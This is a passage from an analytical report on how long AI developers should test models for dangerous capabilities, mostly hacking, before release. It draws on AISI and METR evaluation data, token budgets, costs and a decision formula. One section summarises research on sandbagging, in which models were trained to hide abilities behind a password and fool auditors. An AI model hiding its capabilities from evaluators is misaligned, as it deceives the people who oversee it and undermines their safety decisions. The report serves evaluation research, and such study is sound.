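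McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, and that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern, with no plateau, for seven models attacking two simulated networks.

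Other researchers did find curves that flatten. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reports a plateau for models from every release period it examined. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 tokens to 100 million. The agents kept improving, but each tenfold increase in tokens eventually helped less than the one before. In that later range, letting one agent continue no longer improves results faster than starting several fresh ones.

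The type of task explains some of this disagreement. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. So testers shouldn't assume that the curve for hacking flattens within the budgets they have tried. For help with a biological weapon, the curve may flatten early because the model gets no feedback from a laboratory. A flat curve there would show that more tokens don't help, but a person with a laboratory might still get further.

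A constant gain per doubling is the kind of slow tail that can make it better to restrict a model immediately than to test it. If going from 10 million tokens to 50 million adds eight points, gaining another eight takes 250 million tokens in total, and eight more takes 1.25 billion.

### Why a single capability doesn't have a constant rate

The smooth curves are averages over many tasks. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at tasks one at a time and found that a model's chance of solving a given task stays close to zero until it has used a certain amount of computing, then climbs steeply. The average rises gradually because tasks differ in how much computing they need.

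For the developer, this means λ is close to zero at first and high later. For example, no model that AISI tested on The Last Ones, its simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer that made a hundred attempts of 10 million tokens each would probably have seen every attempt fail and learned almost nothing after the first.

Testers can estimate the minimum in advance. AISI compared 78 of its hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that the computing an agent needs rises with the time the task would take a skilled person. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that would take the person an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. A developer worried about an attack that would take an expert a week should therefore budget for billions of tokens per attempt, although the estimate is rough and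 newer models may need fewer.

The token budget also affects the headline measures of capability. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

Shorter tests can provide some of this information. Jorgensen and colleagues find that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens are enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But new models also solve tasks that no earlier model could, and these are hard to predict from short runs. These tasks matter most in a search for a new dangerous capability.

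Besides adding computing power, testers can increase a model's success by letting it submit more than one answer, which raised the score by 6 points on FrontierMath and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and only 9 when it didn't. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets that feedback automatically, so a test without it will understate what the attacker could do.

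### What the Zero Energy test measured

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network's designers planted no route for an attacker to find (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

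| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI's staff have as much experience testing models for hacking ability as almost anyone, so their surprise is a reason to be wary of anyone's prior for the next model.

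If the detection rate is constant, λ equals ln 2 divided by the median time. This gives 7.6 per week of continuous running for GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.7 for GPT-6 Astra, both well above the 0.5 in the running example.

The constant rate is only an approximation here too. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If the rate had been constant, there would have been about a 94% chance that at least one of the twelve runs finished sooner. The attack probably requires a minimum amount of work, as the per-task curves suggest.

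The rates may also be higher than they would be in a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for testing what a model can do, but the public version may behave differently.

A more basic limitation is that the table compares three models tested in the same way, while λ describes how quickly more work on one model would reveal what it can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Sol failed every attempt. Sol may lack the ability, or it may need a better scaffold or a larger budget, and only further work on Sol could show which. The step from Sol's failures to Astra's successes shows how fast models are improving and should not be read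 as a return on elicitation.

Repeated attempts by one model come closer to what the rule needs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, each with 100 million tokens. If its true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would miss the capability 70% of the time, and testers would need nine attempts to reduce that chance to below 5%. But with only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and at 7% testers would need more than forty attempts.

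### How often do the methods fail altogether?

The clearest evidence on κ, the out-of-reach share, comes from models that researchers trained to hide an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team trained these two to imitate a weaker model's answers so that their mistakes would look genuine.

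The other team had 160 person-hours to find the two models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. It missed one of the two and wrongly accused all three honest models.

The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of the models that had been hiding it. Training to discourage refusals didn't work, and neither did training on correct answers from different tests.

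Even with fine-tuning, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the training sometimes also improved honest models. These errors would matter less to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because if training on one example is enough to make a model dangerously capable, an attacker with fine-tuning access could do the same, whether or not the model had been hiding anything.

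An earlier paper, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), reported better results from fine-tuning on other material. A few good demonstrations often recovered a hidden ability, even when they came from a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without showing the model any, often worked too but was less reliable. Taylor and colleagues' models were harder to unlock because a team had built them to defeat the testers.

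These results show that κ depends on the method. Without fine-tuning, testers spent 160 hours and failed to expose one of the two models, but fine-tuning with a demonstration from the right test unlocked both. Two successes out of two are still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a method that fails on 78% of such models. To show that κ was below the 3.6% ceiling in the running example, testers would need about 82 successes in a row on models with different hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate a detection rate, and that a model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might be harder to unlock.

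A small token budget can also prevent a tester from finding a capability. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, so a tester limited to 10 million would have missed them however often they repeated the test. The share must be higher among tasks the models could do, because they couldn't do all of them. If those tasks were typical of dangerous capabilities, κ for that tester would be more than twice the ceiling, and the developer should restrict the model.

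A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the danger being tested. Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office network before it reached the equipment, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. McFadyen and colleagues report that a later version of Mythos Preview completed both networks. The model had changed, so this doesn't prove that the first test missed something, but any reassurance from the earlier failure would have been brief.

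Ordinary differences in elicitation method can also have large effects. The AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that elicitation method mattered much more than model version on some agent tasks. A developer that tests a new model with last year's scaffold could therefore miss a large improvement.

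### What does a week of testing cost?

Published prices for computing are low. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, paid between less than $1 and nearly $100 per run. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation of five runs on each of 107 tasks, which would cost about $5,400 at AISI's average price.

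Prices also vary widely between models. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

If computing were the only cost, a developer following the rule would spend very little by the standards of an AI company. Suppose a missed capability would cause $1 billion of extra harm. With a detection rate per dollar calculated from the median costs from Zero Energy, the developer would spend about $3,700 on elicitation for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra and $8,800 for one like GPT-6 Astra.

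People and time cost far more. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, with help from an outside security firm. METR's budget of a few million dollars for a month of testing comes to between $500,000 and $1 million a week, not counting any delay to the model's release. One unit of c in the running example is therefore probably at least that large for a thorough evaluation.

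Low computing prices also suggest that testers could afford longer runs. METR recommended in 2024 that the computing budget for a task be at least twice what a person would charge to do it. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours. If the expert charged $100 an hour, METR's recommended budget would be at least $4,000 per attempt, nearly fifty times the $85 that AISI spent on a run with Claude Opus.

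Irregular proposes choosing the budget for each run by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high for short runs, which rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Testers can use the budget with the lowest cost per success. This is a good way to maximize λ per dollar, but it doesn't determine how many runs to make, and testers can't calculate the cost per success for a capability they have never elicited.

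### How much do delay and harm cost?

The evidence on B and L consists mostly of individual cases and stated tolerances. OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some idea of how long a restriction can last. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was delaying the release because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in testing. OpenAI said more cautiously that it could not rule out such abilities, and that it had expanded the testing of its safeguards.

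OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated as "Critical", in the middle of November, so it withheld models of that kind for no more than about fifteen weeks. If the main loss from a week of testing is a week of delay, this suggests a B of up to 15 for the delay itself, plus whatever users lose because of the safeguards. The running example uses a B of 50.

If B is 15 and the other numbers stay the same, the 12.4-week test is barely better than restricting the model immediately, and the ceiling on κ falls from 3.6% to about 0.06%. The length of the best test doesn't change, so a developer and its critics could agree on how long a test should last but disagree about whether to run it.

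Data on harm are even scarcer. Bova and colleagues left harm out of their model and noted that, without such data, developers found it hard to set limits on risk instead of capability. Stated risk tolerances offer an indirect estimate. METR gave the example of a developer that accepts less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over its lifetime, which might require keeping the risk from its next few increases in scale below 0.1%.

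If a developer is willing to release a model when the chance that it is dangerous is below 0.1%, then L is about 1,000 times B, compared with 20 times in the running example. With B at 50, L would be about 50,000, the best test would last 20 weeks instead of 12.4, and the ceiling on κ would again fall to about 0.06%. METR offered the 0.1% figure only as an example, and it refers to the chance of a catastrophe. Many dangerous capabilities would never lead to one, so the implied L is probably too high.

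A restriction may prevent harm only temporarily. The Decoder reports that on The Last Ones, open models, which anyone can download, were about seven months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from attackers for about seven months, and L should include only the harm they would do in that time, plus anything defenders gain from the delay. B would also shrink, because users could soon switch to an open model. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent advances.

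### From measured rates to weeks of testing

The next table puts the measured detection rates into the formula for e*, with c = 1 and L = 1000 as before. The rows for Mythos Preview assume that testers make one attempt a day, which is a guess.

| Measurement | λ per week | Best fixed test | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 7.6 | 1.2 weeks | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 2.7 | 2.9 weeks | 3.3 |
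| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, 30% success rate | 2.5 | 3.1 weeks | 3.5 |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, 7% success rate | 0.48 | 12.8 weeks | 14.9 |

The recommended test length ranges from just over one week to almost thirteen weeks. Most of this variation comes from uncertainty about one model's success rate after ten attempts, so a few dozen more attempts would narrow the range considerably.

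Until someone makes these measurements, the developer should assume the lower rate, 0.48, and test for 12.8 weeks. If the true rate is 7.6, its largest regret will be 12.8 instead of 1.3. But if it assumes 7.6 and tests for only 1.2 weeks when the true rate is 0.48, it will miss a dangerous capability more than half the time, and its largest regret will be about 570.

Even 0.48 may be too high, because researchers can calculate a detection rate only for capabilities that someone has elicited, and those hardest to elicit never enter the data. The table includes no data from Sol, although Sol's failures would be the most important observations if it turned out to have the ability.

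The rates also apply only if a suitable test already exists. A developer that had to build something like Zero Energy first would spend about 22 weeks before its first attempt. If those weeks count the same as weeks of testing, the largest regret would be about 23 for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra and 25 for one like GPT-6 Astra. Testing would still be better than restricting the model at once if B were 50, but not if B were 15. The developer can avoid most of this loss by building the test before the model is ready and reusing it for later models.
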